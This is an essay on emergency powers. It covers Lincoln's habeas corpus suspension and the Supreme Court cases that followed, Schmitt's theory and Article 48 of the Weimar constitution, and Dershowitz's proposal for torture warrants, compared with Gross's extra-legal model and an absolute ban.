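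Dueholm thinks these rules would have crippled Lincoln's policy, because many prisoners had committed no crime for which a grand jury could indict them. Lincoln made the same point in a public letter to the New York Democrat Erastus Corning in June 1863, defending arrests made to prevent harm rather than punish it. Lincoln signed the act and did not challenge it, but the War Department said its records were incomplete, and Dueholm finds no sign that it ever sent the lists. Dueholm concludes, with some admiration, that the president had "successfully evaded the law."

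Dueholm adds that judges could do nothing without the lists, but this overlooks the act's third section. Under that section, if no list arrived within twenty days, a prisoner whom the grand jury had not indicted could have a petition submitted to the judge and be released on the same terms. The case of one prisoner who used this procedure reached the Supreme Court.

### *Milligan* and *Mitchell v. Clark*

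In October 1864 the army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the war, at his home. A military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. A federal grand jury met in Indianapolis in January 1865 and adjourned without indicting him. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) all nine justices agreed that the Habeas Corpus Suspension Act of 1863 entitled him to release.

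The justices disagreed over whether Congress could have authorized military trials of civilians. Five, led by Lincoln's friend and appointee David Davis, held that neither the president nor Congress may try civilians before soldiers where the ordinary courts are open. They reasoned that suspending habeas corpus lets the government hold a person but does not let it invent a new way of trying him. The other four thought that Congress could have authorized such trials but had not. Because the arrest came after the act of 1863, the Court did not have to decide whether Lincoln could lawfully suspend the writ alone in 1861, and it has never decided that question.

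The timing of *Milligan* weakens it as an example of a court restraining a president, because Lincoln was dead and the Confederacy had surrendered by then. Justice Davis admitted in his opinion that the temper of the times had not allowed calm discussion of the question during the war. The decision also had limited effect. Military trials continued in the occupied South, and in 1942 the Court ruled that *Milligan* covered only people who had not joined the enemy's forces, which allowed Franklin Roosevelt to try German saboteurs before a military commission.

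Congress responded to *Milligan* within months. In March 1867, almost six years after the first arrest and nearly two years after the war, it passed an act that approved and legalized the president's wartime orders on martial law, military trials and the arrest of people accused of aiding the rebellion. The act closely follows the wording of the 1861 act but applies it to arrests, which suggests that Congress did not think the earlier act had covered them.

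Hardly anyone recovered money. Merryman sued Cadwalader for $50,000 in early 1863, and Connor reports that the suit did not succeed. Milligan sued the general who had ordered his arrest and won in 1871, but limits in the statutes reduced his award to five dollars.

The Supreme Court upheld the indemnity in *Mitchell v. Clark* (1884). A tenant in St. Louis had paid his rent to the army during the war on a general's orders, and his landlord later sued him for the money. The Court held that the two-year limit barred the claim. It added that Congress can later ratify whatever it could have authorized beforehand, and that it is not unusual for a government to pass such an act after a crisis. Justice Stephen Field dissented.

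Under this rule, Congress cannot ratify an act it could never have authorized. In the view of the *Milligan* majority, such acts include the military trial of a civilian where the courts are open. But the Constitution plainly lets some branch of the government allow detention during a rebellion, so ratification could repair the defect Taney had found in Merryman's arrest, which was that the wrong branch had suspended the writ.

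### Did Lincoln claim a power or ask for forgiveness?

Scholars who discuss Lincoln's conduct in 1861 tend to say either that he believed the Constitution gave him the power to suspend habeas corpus, or that he knew he had gone beyond the law and trusted Congress to put it right.

Introducing *Proclamation Suspending the Writ of Habeas Corpus* in an edition of Lincoln's writings, Terence Ball (2013) says that Lincoln claimed the power to suspend the writ on constitutional grounds and was far from acting outside the Constitution. Most of what Lincoln wrote on the subject supports this. In July 1861 he argued that the framers could not have meant for a danger to run its course until Congress assembled. His Corning letter of June 1863, written three months after Congress had authorized suspension, does not mention the new act. Later that month he told a group of Ohio Democrats that in a rebellion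 somebody must decide what public safety requires, and that the commander-in-chief "is the man who holds the power."

Legal History Blog describes Lincoln as going "stovepipe hat in hand" to ask Congress to ratify an otherwise extralegal usurpation, and quotes his phrase "whether strictly legal or not" as evidence. In his July 1861 message to Congress, however, that phrase refers to the enlargement of the army and navy, and he defended the suspension of habeas corpus as lawful. Much of the dispute comes from applying what he said about the army to the arrests.

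Lincoln's letter of April 1864 to Albert Hodges, a Kentucky newspaper editor, is harder to place. Lincoln was explaining his policy on slavery, not the arrests, and wrote that measures "otherwise unconstitutional, might become lawful, by becoming indispensable" to preserving the Constitution through preserving the nation. That goes further than anything in the July message. It bases a legal power on necessity rather than on any clause of the Constitution, an idea that Gross's model rules out.

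Gross opens *Chaos and Rules* with Lincoln's question about "all the laws but one" as the classic statement of the dilemma. But by Gross's own conditions, the suspension is a poor example of the answer he proposes. Lincoln raised the possibility that he had broken the law but rejected it, and Congress did not explicitly approve the suspension in 1861. Lincoln's enlargement of the army fits those conditions much better. He disclosed it, admitted that it might be illegal, asked Congress to ratify it and got ratification within five weeks. Even so, he added that he had done nothing beyond the "competency of Congress," the same limit that the Court adopted in *Mitchell v. Clark*.

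In *Lincoln's Constitution* (2003), the legal scholar Daniel Farber similarly divides Lincoln's acts into lawful and unlawful ones, but by different reasoning. The New Republic's *Lincoln v. Lincoln* quotes his conclusion that most of what Lincoln did "was in fact constitutional," including suspension and martial law "in actual areas of war or insurrection." Farber thinks Lincoln breached the Constitution by expanding the regular army, extending military courts too far in the North, and interfering with free speech in some cases. He treats later approval as a partial cure. According to FindLaw, he thinks Lincoln either acted within his powers or soon obtained authorization, so any infringement was comparatively slight.

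Farber's position fits Maryland in April 1861 very well. It fits September 1862 less well, when Lincoln suspended the writ in peaceful states after having had several chances to ask Congress. Dueholm, who defends a full presidential power to suspend the writ, asks whether a power that exists only while Congress is away would lapse when Congress returns and revive if it goes home without acting. He finds nothing in the Constitution's text to support a power that comes and goes.

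Dueholm himself argues from the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Supreme Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and held that a president may fight a rebellion without waiting for a declaration of war. The Constitution allows suspension only in rebellion or invasion, and he says it would be absurd if a president could fight such a war alone but needed permission to use the power designed for it. On the suspension clause's place in Article I, he follows the Philadelphia lawyer Horace Binney, who noted in 1862 that the drafting committee had moved it there from the article on the judiciary.

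This answers Taney's argument from placement, but it has a serious drawback. If the power belongs to the president alone, Congress cannot set conditions on it, and Dueholm accepts that the duty to release prisoners was unconstitutional in Lincoln's view. The president who wants to make the arrests would then also decide when the emergency ends. Benjamin Curtis, a former Supreme Court justice who had dissented in *Dred Scott*, made this complaint in a pamphlet of October 1862. He supported the war, but he thought that a president who could suspend habeas corpus on an implied power to subdue the enemy could set aside every other provision of the Constitution for the same reason.

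A few people at the time took a position close to Gross's. Yoo quotes Republican newspapers that thought the suspension necessary but wanted the courts to record it as a violation, so that it would "stand as a warning" and not become a precedent. In Missouri, which Lincoln's order did not cover, General William Harney told a federal judge that the crisis obliged him to follow a "higher law," even if he seemed to be violating legal forms. Harney came closer than Lincoln to openly admitting that he was breaking the law, and nobody punished him. The judge, Samuel Treat, wrote an opinion defending his authority to issue the writ. Within weeks the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish Treat's post, but it failed in the Senate.

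### How well the public judged

Lincoln was as well placed as anyone to win ratification honestly, because the danger was real, he defended his actions in public, and a functioning legislature debated them. The results are still discouraging for a model that depends on the public's verdict.

The Congress that judged Lincoln's actions was not independent of him. Most Southern members had left, and Republicans controlled both houses. Members who doubted that the suspension was legal had strong reasons to keep quiet during a war, and those who thought it was legal had Trumbull's reason to avoid a vote. By the time Congress acted, the army had arrested thousands of people, and refusing to indemnify the officers would have exposed many of them to lawsuits while they were still fighting.

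Voters had a chance to intervene before Congress passed the indemnity. In the autumn of 1862, weeks after the nationwide proclamation, Democrats campaigned against the arrests, emancipation, and the conduct of the war. They gained about thirty House seats and won the governorship of New York, though Republicans and their allies kept control of the House. But the outgoing Congress passed the indemnity on March 3, 1863, the last day of its term, and the members elected in 1862 did not meet until December. The election that came closest to a judgment on the arrests therefore had no effect on the vote to excuse them.

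Lincoln won about 55 percent of the popular vote in 1864, which Dueholm takes as evidence that the public stayed with him. The Democratic platform condemned the arrests, but voters were also weighing whether to continue the war, and Union forces had captured Atlanta two months before the election. The Democratic candidate, General George McClellan, had helped arrange the arrest of the Maryland legislators in 1861. Voters who wanted both to win the war and to punish the arrests had no candidate who represented both positions.

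No senior official suffered serious consequences. Cadwalader was never punished for his contempt of court, and Seward stayed in office until 1869. A future president considering a similar step would see little personal risk in this record.

Congress has kept the power to suspend habeas corpus that Taney said it had. Connor counts three suspensions since the Civil War, in South Carolina in 1871, the Philippines in 1905 and Hawaii in 1941, and Congress had authorized each of them. But presidents have also drawn on Lincoln to claim much wider powers. Harry Truman's lawyers cited Lincoln's wartime measures in 1952 when they unsuccessfully defended the seizure of the steel mills. Richard Nixon paraphrased Lincoln's letter to Hodges when he defended his own conduct in a 1977 television interview. In May 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, told a Senate committee that she believed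 the president could suspend habeas corpus without Congress, while the Trump administration was considering doing so in immigration cases.

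## Schmitt's state of exception and Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Lincoln and Taney disagreed about who could suspend habeas corpus, but both looked to the Constitution for the answer. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that a constitution could at best name the person who decides in an emergency, without telling that person when to act or what to do. He developed this view in *Dictatorship* (1921) and *Political Theology* (1922), early in the Weimar Republic, the democracy Germans founded after the First World War. Article 48 of the republic's constitution gave the president broad emergency powers, and by 1932 the national government was ruling mainly by emergency decree. In 1933 Adolf Hitler's government used the same article to suspend civil liberties.

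### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt began with ordinary law, arguing that somebody has to decide what a general rule means in a particular case, and that the rule's content does not settle who that is. Lars Vinx, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, objects that legal systems also contain rules of competence, which assign the final decision to a particular court or official. A court's final ruling may bind everyone even if it is mistaken, but that does not put the court above the law.

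Schmitt could reply by pointing to extreme cases. He argued that legal rules presuppose a normal situation. In a civil war, officials who keep applying the usual rules will get haphazard results and may obstruct the effort to end the fighting. Legislators cannot solve the problem by writing special rules for emergencies, because they cannot foresee what the next emergency will be or how to overcome it. Somebody must therefore decide both whether the situation is exceptional and what to do about it. *Political Theology* begins with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the state of exception." Schmitt used "state of exception" to mean a situation in which the sovereign suspends the legal order to save the state. The constitution need not mention a sovereign, as long as someone can in fact suspend the law and restore order by force.

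This conclusion goes further than the premises allow. Legislators cannot list every emergency, but they can set many limits on emergency power without predicting the next crisis. For example, they can make emergency measures lapse after thirty days unless parliament renews them, or forbid officials ever to torture prisoners. Schmitt could answer that a ruler who expects the country to fall will ignore such rules. Some would, but whether they succeed depends on soldiers, judges and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate.

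Another difficulty Vinx raises is that many present-day democracies plainly have a legal order, even though nobody in them could successfully suspend the whole of it. He concludes that Schmitt must be making a claim about legitimacy, namely that law deserves obedience only where a sovereign has secured a shared idea of normal life. In a divided society people disagree about what is normal, so the sovereign has to take sides, which Schmitt accepted. In *The Concept of the Political* (1927) he defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy, and his theory allows a sovereign to suppress or expel internal enemies to create the unity that law supposedly needs.

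### Restoring a constitution or replacing it

In *Dictatorship*, Schmitt distinguished two uses of exceptional power. A commissarial dictator sets the law aside for a time to save the existing constitution. His model was the Roman republic, where the consuls, at the senate's proposal, could give one citizen absolute power for up to six months to deal with a crisis. A sovereign dictator sets the constitution aside to create a new one, and claims to act for the people, as the revolutionary governments of France did in the 1790s. No law can authorize a sovereign dictator, because the old constitution is gone and the new one is not yet in force.

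People who write emergency powers into a constitution want the commissarial kind of dictatorship. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter defended it in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) and listed eleven conditions for keeping it constitutional. One was that the people who will hold the power must never be the ones who decide to begin using it. But Rossiter's greatest constitutional dictator was Lincoln, who, as Rossiter admitted, had appointed himself. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), uses this example to argue that Rossiter's conditions do not really bind anyone. Several depend on what is necessary, and the dictator will judge that. Dyzenhaus suspects that Schmitt himself did not expect his distinction to hold in practice.

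### What Article 48 allowed

Under Article 48, if public security and order were "seriously disturbed or endangered," the president could take the measures needed to restore them, using the army if necessary. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression, freedom of assembly and property. Another paragraph let him use the army against a German state that failed to carry out its duties under national law.

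The chancellor or a minister had to countersign each measure. The president had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, without delay, and withdraw the measure if a majority demanded it. The article left the details to a later statute, but the Reichstag never passed one, so no statute defined a disturbance of public order, set a time limit or listed the permitted measures. The government considered a bill in 1926 but dropped it after President Paul von Hindenburg objected to any narrowing of his powers.

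Article 25 also weakened the Reichstag's main check on the president, its right to revoke emergency measures. *Reichstag (Weimar Republic)* explains that the president could dissolve the Reichstag under this article, though only once for the same reason. He could therefore dissolve it for revoking a measure. New elections could take up to sixty days, and the deputies could not revoke anything in the meantime.

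Schmitt read Article 48 broadly. Most constitutional lawyers thought the president could suspend only the seven listed rights and had to respect the rest of the constitution. In 1924 Schmitt argued that the list did not limit the president's general power to take necessary measures. He still described the president as a commissarial dictator, who could not abolish the constitution and whose measures were not statutes. By 1931 he was defending presidential decrees that had the force of statutes.

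### From Ebert to Hindenburg

Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until 1925, used Article 48 often. According to the study notes *Article 48*, he used it 63 times in 1923 and 1924, when the republic faced hyperinflation, a Communist rising in Hamburg and Hitler's attempted coup in Munich. On the night of the Munich coup, Ebert gave executive power to the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt, who returned it in February 1924. This temporary transfer of power was close to Schmitt's commissarial dictatorship, and the republic survived.

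Ebert's decrees also left bad precedents. Some regulated the economy, which stretched the meaning of public order. In October 1923 he authorized the national government to depose the ministers of Saxony's coalition government of Social Democrats and Communists, but took no similar action against Bavaria's right-wing government, which was openly defying Berlin.

The last government with a dependable majority in the Reichstag fell in March 1930. After that, according to the Museum de Fundatie's notes on John Heartfield's photomontages, Hindenburg appointed chancellors who had no parliamentary majority. The first was Heinrich Brüning, who wanted to close the budget deficit by raising taxes and cutting spending. The Reichstag's power under Article 48 to annul decrees quickly failed as a check, as the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *July 1930* shows. On July 16 the Reichstag rejected Brüning's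 budget bill by 256 votes to 193, and he put a modified version into force by decree. Two days later the Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to annul the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag, and the government reissued the decree with some changes.

In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107, which gave the Social Democrats, still the largest party, reason to avoid another election. In December they voted against repealing a new set of austerity decrees because repeal could have led to another dissolution, according to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*. They had also negotiated some concessions for workers. The Reichstag could still revoke decrees, but its members were afraid to do so.

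Historians usually give these yearly totals:

| Year | Statutes passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees under Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60 |

*Article 48 (Weimar Constitution)* gives a total of 109 decrees, though some histories count 66 for 1932 alone. The totals probably understate the change, since a single decree could cover wages, rents, taxes and interest rates. The Reichstag met 94 times in 1930 and only 13 times in 1932.

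The political theorist William Scheuerman (2000) calls the governments of 1930 to 1933 "quasi-constitutional" and notes that Schmitt was a prominent adviser to them. Their economic decrees are a clear case of accommodation, because a budget deficit, though serious, is hard to see as a threat to public order that the army might help to end.

The rule against dissolving the Reichstag twice for the same reason did not help much either. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved a newly elected Reichstag, citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of his latest economic decree. The deputies still voted 512 to 42 to repeal the decree and declare no confidence in the government. The government treated the vote as void because Hindenburg had already signed the dissolution order.

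### Prussia in 1932

About three-fifths of Germans lived in Prussia, which had its own police force and a government led by Social Democrats. That government lost its majority in April 1932 but stayed on as a caretaker because the new state parliament could not agree on a successor. Franz von Papen, a conservative who became chancellor in June, wanted to remove it. On July 17 a Nazi march through Altona, then a Prussian city next to Hamburg, ended in shooting that killed 18 people. Three days later Papen used a decree under Article 48 to depose the Prussian ministers and take over as commissioner. Hindenburg had signed the decree, undated, on July 14, before the violence that Papen used to justify it.

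The ministers sued rather than call a strike or order the police to resist. *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* (Dyzenhaus, 1997) examines the case, compares Schmitt with two other legal theorists, Hans Kelsen and Hermann Heller, and sides with Heller. Schmitt represented the national government in court, and Heller represented the Social Democrats in the Prussian parliament. In October the court rejected the charge that Prussia had failed in its duties to the nation, and let the ministers keep the right to represent Prussia in the upper house. But it also held that the president could temporarily transfer their executive powers to a commissioner. Each side could claim a partial victory, but the ruling left Papen in control of the police.

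### The decree of February 1933 and Schmitt's part

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933. Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, took charge of the Prussian police, which Papen had already put under national control. On February 27 an arsonist set fire to the Reichstag. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which cited Article 48, suspended all seven rights listed in that article "until further notice" and allowed the national government to take over the states. Police arrested thousands of Communists. The decree stayed in force until 1945.

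On March 23 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with armed Nazis in the building and the Communist deputies in jail or in hiding. The act let the cabinet make laws, including ones that violated the constitution. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* says that Hitler relied on the precedent of Article 48 to pass it. The act was legally separate from Article 48, because it was a constitutional amendment that needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichstag. However, the decree of February 28 authorized the arrests that made this majority certain.

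Schmitt had not supported the Nazis before 1933. In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932) he had argued that no majority, however large, could lawfully use the amendment procedure to overturn the constitution's fundamental principles. The Enabling Act was invalid by that argument, but he welcomed it in print, joined the Nazi party in May 1933, and campaigned to remove Jewish influence from German legal scholarship. Rivals who considered him an opportunist forced him out of his leading position in 1936. Scholars still argue whether he acted from ambition or conviction. Vinx, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers the case for conviction strong, given Schmitt's antisemitism and his hostility to liberal law.

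Schmitt also defended the killings of June 30 to July 2, 1934, when Hitler had at least 85 people murdered, including former allies and a former chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher. On July 3 the cabinet issued a one-sentence law that declared the killings lawful as self-defence by the state. The law resembled an act of indemnity in form, but it had none of the value of ratification, because the men who ordered the killings also passed it and nobody was free to object.

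### Did Article 48 destroy the republic?

One answer is that legalized emergency powers caused much of the damage. Between 1930 and 1932, Germans got used to government by decree, and parties in the Reichstag had less need to compromise on a budget when the president could impose one. Civil servants and police officers also obeyed measures that looked lawful. The Prussian ministers went to court in 1932 partly because Papen had a signed decree. If he had arrived with soldiers and no legal authority, the ministers might still have given way, but their police would have had a clearer reason to resist.

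The other answer blames the people who held power and the weakness of the checks. Ebert used the same text in a worse crisis and gave the powers back. Hindenburg and his advisers wanted a government that did not depend on parliament, and Article 48 was a convenient way to get one. The historian Matthew Stibbe shows that emergency powers also had democratic defenders. In late 1923 the Reichstag passed two enabling acts. The centrist parties had concluded from the war that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms was better than handing full powers to the army, and could even strengthen democracy. Dyzenhaus recalls a remark by Theodor Heuss, the first president of postwar Germany, that Weimar fell because it had too few democrats, not because of its constitution. Heuss himself had voted for the 1933 Enabling Act as a liberal deputy.

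The second answer explains more, because the same article had different results under two presidents. But the two explanations overlap, since a better text would have made Hindenburg's plans harder to carry out. Article 48 required a majority to stop a decree. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed the reverse in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), where an emergency ends unless the legislature keeps renewing it at short intervals, by a larger majority each time. Papen, who had 42 votes in September 1932, could not have governed by decree for long under such a rule. Dyzenhaus objects that Ackerman relies on courts to enforce the rule while starting from the premise that courts fail in emergencies. Some newer constitutions have stronger checks, including South Korea's, which were tested in 2024.

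Hitler's two predecessors as chancellor both considered breaking the constitution openly. In August 1932 Hindenburg agreed in principle that Papen could dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the election beyond the legal limit of sixty days, but Papen did not go through with it. His successor, Schleicher, asked for the same thing in January 1933, partly to keep Hitler out. Hindenburg refused, saying that all sides would see it as a breach of the constitution. Ludwig Kaas, the leader of the Catholic Centre Party, also warned Schleicher against the plan and blamed Schmitt's theories for it. A week after refusing Schleicher's request, Hindenburg legally appointed Hitler chancellor.

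An unlawful act might have prevented a catastrophe, and respect for the law was one reason nobody committed it. This gives only limited support to the argument for extra-legal action, because Papen and Schleicher also wanted to end parliamentary government, and a Reichstag they had dissolved could not have judged them.

### Is Gross's model a liberal version of Schmitt's?

Gross agrees with Schmitt that general rules cannot cover every extreme case. Dyzenhaus argues that anyone who accepts this concedes too much to Schmitt. He wants to show that law can govern emergencies, and he names two ways it may fail to. In a legal black hole, the law does not limit officials at all. In a grey hole, some legal limits exist, but they are so weak that officials can do almost as they please. He considers grey holes worse, because their procedures make arbitrary power look lawful.

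Dyzenhaus's doctoral research on South African judges under apartheid helps explain why he fears such spaces. A 1963 statute let the police detain people for up to ninety days at a time, until they answered questions satisfactorily. Albie Sachs, a detainee who later became a judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, asked for books and writing materials. Two judges ruled for him, because taking away his books would punish a man whom no court had convicted. The highest court reversed them in *Rossouw v. Sachs* (1964), reasoning that the statute was meant to put psychological pressure on detainees to talk and that judges should interpret it accordingly. Dyzenhaus believes the ruling encouraged the security police to think they could torture detainees with impunity. His example is good evidence that officials will abuse a space that the courts decline to supervise. But the police detained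 people under a statute, so it also supports Gross's suspicion of emergency legislation.

Dyzenhaus makes three criticisms of Gross's model. He argues that officials will learn to expect an act of indemnity and will then treat later forgiveness as advance permission. The near-automatic reimbursement of American officers suggests that he is right, at least about money. He also points out that Gross applies the law after the act, through prosecutions, pardons and indemnity statutes, and so cannot consistently place emergencies outside it. His third criticism concerns an idea Gross later considered, that the constitution itself might contain the power to act outside the law. Gross saw that whoever held such a power could use it to escape every limit on it.

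Dyzenhaus wants legislators to plan for emergencies with statutes that let judges supervise officials, instead of having officials act outside the law. He says a statute that merely authorizes officials to act provides only rule by law. The rule of law requires more, including a real chance for detainees to contest their detention. He admits that the courts' record in emergencies is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous." In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), for instance, Britain's highest court let a minister detain people on his own belief that they were dangerous, even though the regulation required "reasonable cause." Lord Atkin dissented, and Dyzenhaus takes such dissents as proof that judges could have decided otherwise. The dissents do show this, but the majority decisions are a better guide to what a government can expect next time.

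Gross had already begun to answer the comparison with Schmitt in *The Normless and Exceptionless Exception* (Gross 2000), which examined Schmitt's theory of emergency powers at length. He later wrote that the theory is unsound as a guide to what should happen but partly accurate as a description of what does. In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross accepts the premise that nobody can list the extreme cases in advance, but denies that unlimited power follows from it. Gross's official has to act first but, unlike Schmitt's sovereign, does not make the final decision, which belongs to the people as sovereign. The norm also stays in force. Gross borrows from Schauer the idea that a duty survives even when there is good reason to override it, so an official who breaks the law in one case, or even in several, must still obey it in the next. His later chapter *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*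 opens with the premise that officials ought to obey the law like everybody else.

These differences are enough to reject the charge that the two theories are the same. Schmitt has no place for an official who admits to a wrong and waits for a verdict. But Gross's answer works only if the public can still give that verdict, and a leader who can suspend the law can also close newspapers, jail deputies and postpone elections. Gross recognizes this problem. He expects officials to feel most restrained where the constitution is old and respected, and cites the liberal thinker Benjamin Constant, who believed that such a constitution could survive a brief suspension but that a new one could not. Weimar's constitution was thirteen years old when Hitler took office. Dyzenhaus's remedy would also have been hard to apply there, since it needs judges who are loyal to the constitution, and many Weimar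 judges had begun their careers under the Kaiser and disliked the republic.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks the debate assumes a boundary that has disappeared. In *State of Exception* (2003) he argues that governments now use exceptional powers routinely, and he treats the detention of terrorism suspects after September 11 as a continuation of a practice dating back at least to the First World War. Schmitt placed the exception outside the law, and constitutional lawyers try to bring it inside. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (2006), a review of Agamben's book, quotes him calling it "neither internal nor external to the juridical order." He prefers to compare it to the Roman *iustitium*, a complete suspension of law, and thinks the comparison with the Roman dictatorship is misleading. The Weimar decrees fit his account well, since no one could have identified the day when the emergency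 became the normal form of government. Dyzenhaus agrees with him about Rossiter but finds his larger conclusions "utterly opaque." He complains that Agamben adopts Schmitt's belief that a judge with no clear rule to apply is free to decide anything, and never considers legal philosophers, such as Ronald Dworkin, who argue that principles still bind the judge.

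## Dershowitz's proposal for torture warrants

Alan Dershowitz wants a rule for the emergency in which the police hold a prisoner who knows where a bomb is. Schmitt argued that legislators cannot write rules for an emergency they cannot foresee, but philosophers have described this one since the eighteenth century. Dershowitz (2004) points out in *The Torture Warrant* that scholars have debated the case for decades, so a government that faces it cannot claim there was no time to prepare a law.

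Dershowitz first made the proposal in Israel in the late 1980s. As he recalls in *Tortured Reasoning*, he was lecturing against the security service's interrogation methods, and people of every political view asked what he would do about a ticking bomb. He decided that people were using a very rare case to excuse a routine practice. He asked them why, if the bomb was the justification, they shouldn't allow the practice only when there was a bomb and require a judge to confirm that each time.

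### What the ticking bomb assumes

Dershowitz quotes a version of the ticking-bomb scenario by Marcy Strauss, a law professor and one of his critics. The New York police are holding a known terrorist, who is lucid and admits to planting a nuclear weapon in the city that will go off within five hours. Other evidence makes the threat credible, there is no time to evacuate, and the police could find the bomb only by extraordinary luck. Strauss asks whether she would really insist that the state refrain from torture.

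The philosopher John Kleinig (2005), in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, traces the argument to an essay that Jeremy Bentham wrote in the late 1770s, and lists six assumptions that make it persuasive. The political scientist Jonathan Allen (2005), in *Warrant to Torture?*, gives a similar list. Between them, they require that:

- a bomb exists and will explode unless someone disarms it;
- there is no time to try anything else;
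- the explosion would be a catastrophe;
- only torture is likely to produce the information;
- the prisoner planted the bomb and still knows where it is, because his accomplices have not moved it;
- he will tell the truth, early enough for the police to use it.

Real officials would have to estimate most of these. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that there is a bomb. If there is one, they are 90 percent sure that the prisoner knows where it is, and equally sure of each later step: that he will talk in time, that he will tell the truth, and that they can then disarm the bomb. The chance that torturing him saves the city is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. If they are 80 percent sure of each step, it is about 33 percent.

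During Algeria's war of independence, police in Algiers caught a man planting a bomb near the gasworks and feared there was a second one. Paul Teitgen, the secretary-general of the prefecture, refused to let them torture him, and no second bomb exploded. Allen, who tells the story, admits that the refusal would have had terrible consequences if Teitgen had been wrong.

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2005), in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, argues that the ticking-bomb story misdescribes real decisions. It puts one person alone with a terrorist, when the real question is what policy should govern professional interrogators. It also assumes that this person knows there is a bomb, knows that the prisoner can find it, and can rely on what he says under torture. People's reactions to the story are therefore a poor guide to what a government should do. She notes that General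 Albano Harguindeguy used a version with an apartment building of two hundred residents to defend torture in Argentina's "dirty war."

Her objection defeats any argument that moves from the ticking-bomb case to a general policy of harsh interrogation. It is weaker against Dershowitz, who wanted the warrant partly to stop people from reasoning that way. But a judge asked for a warrant would face the same uncertainty as the police, with less time to think.

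### The argument for a warrant

Dershowitz says he is against torture "as a normative matter," but he deliberately declined to say whether he would personally approve of it in an extreme case. His argument is about what a state should do if it is going to torture anyway, and it has three premises:

1. Officials already torture in secret, and would certainly do so if they thought it would prevent a mass killing.
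2. Secret torture is worse than torture for which someone has to answer publicly.
3. If officials needed a judge's approval first, they would torture less often, less severely and for less time.

He concludes that a democracy should require a warrant for any torture at all.

To support the first premise, he cites a 2003 *New York Times* report that American interrogators were making detainees stand naked with their hands chained to the ceiling. He also cites a Florida case in which police choked a kidnapper until he told them where his victim was. Nobody charged the officers, and in *Leon v. Wainwright* (1984) a federal appeals court called them "concerned officers acting in a reasonable manner."

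Dershowitz also believes that the public would favour torture in a real case of imminent mass terrorism. But in a January 2005 Gallup poll that Scheppele cites, 59 percent of 1,008 American adults said they would not approve of torturing known terrorists, even ones who knew details of future attacks. Some might have answered differently if they had been asked about a bomb that was about to explode.

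Dershowitz's best example for the second premise is Paul Aussaresses, a French general who wrote in a memoir that he had supervised torture in Algeria. French prosecutors charged him with trying to justify the torture, not with the torture itself. Dershowitz argues that citizens cannot judge what they do not know about, and he is willing to give a horrible practice some legitimacy if that brings it into the open. William Schulz, the director of Amnesty International USA, asked whether he would also support warrants for police brutality, police perjury and prisoner rape. Dershowitz replied with "a heuristic 'yes,'" if warrants would bring these abuses under judicial control.

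The answer is consistent, but it implies that any abuse officials refuse to give up would qualify for a licence. Dershowitz mostly compares warrants with a ban that nobody enforces, and says little about enforcing the ban better. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, objects that he also overlooks the people who already expose torture, including journalists, United Nations investigators and Amnesty itself.

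### What the warrant would say

Dershowitz would prefer a judge to sign the warrant, because judges are supposed to weigh liberty against security. He would also accept one from a senior member of the executive, and in a later article he names the president as a possibility. The methods would have to be non-lethal and cause no lasting injury. His example is a sterilized needle under the fingernails, and Kleinig reports that he wants medical supervision. The prisoner would first have a chance to talk. If he refused, Allen explains, he would receive immunity from any prosecution arising from what he said under torture.

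Dershowitz is vaguer about the evidence a judge would need. Allen, drawing on the legal scholar Seth Kreimer, finds that Dershowitz moves between "compelling evidence" and "probable cause," the ordinary standard for a search, and does not make clear whether interrogators could torture suspects or only convicted terrorists. Sanford Levinson, a law professor who broadly supports the proposal, would require that the prisoner appear before the judge and that the judge's name be published.

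The warrant would also conflict with international law. The United Nations Convention Against Torture, which the United States has ratified, rules out war or "any other public emergency" as a justification for torture. Congress could pass a statute creating torture warrants, but the country would then breach the treaty.

### One prisoner under three designs

Under a warrant system, if the police in Strauss's story wanted to torture their prisoner, they would take the confession and the other evidence to a judge, who would probably sign a warrant within minutes. The interrogator would be safe from punishment as long as he followed the warrant, even if the confession turned out to be a boast and there was no bomb.

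Under Gross's model, the interrogator decides without asking anyone for permission, has to disclose what he did, and waits to see whether prosecutors, a jury, the president or Congress will forgive him. Under an absolute ban, he has no lawful way to torture the prisoner and no promise that anyone will consider forgiving him. He goes on trial if he breaks the law, and the city is destroyed if he obeys it and every assumption in the story is true. Kleinig would have the state prosecute him for a serious crime and, if he is convicted, consider his motives and whether he reported the act when sentencing him.

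| | Torture warrant | Gross's model | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, before the act | The interrogator, then the public | The legislature, in advance and for every case |
| What record exists | The application and the order, perhaps sealed | The official's own disclosure, then any trial or debate | None, unless someone exposes the act |
| What the interrogator risks | Little, if he follows the order | Prosecution and a lawsuit, unless the public ratifies the act | Conviction, perhaps with a reduced sentence |
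| What the prisoner can claim | Probably nothing | Damages, even if the public forgives the official | Damages |

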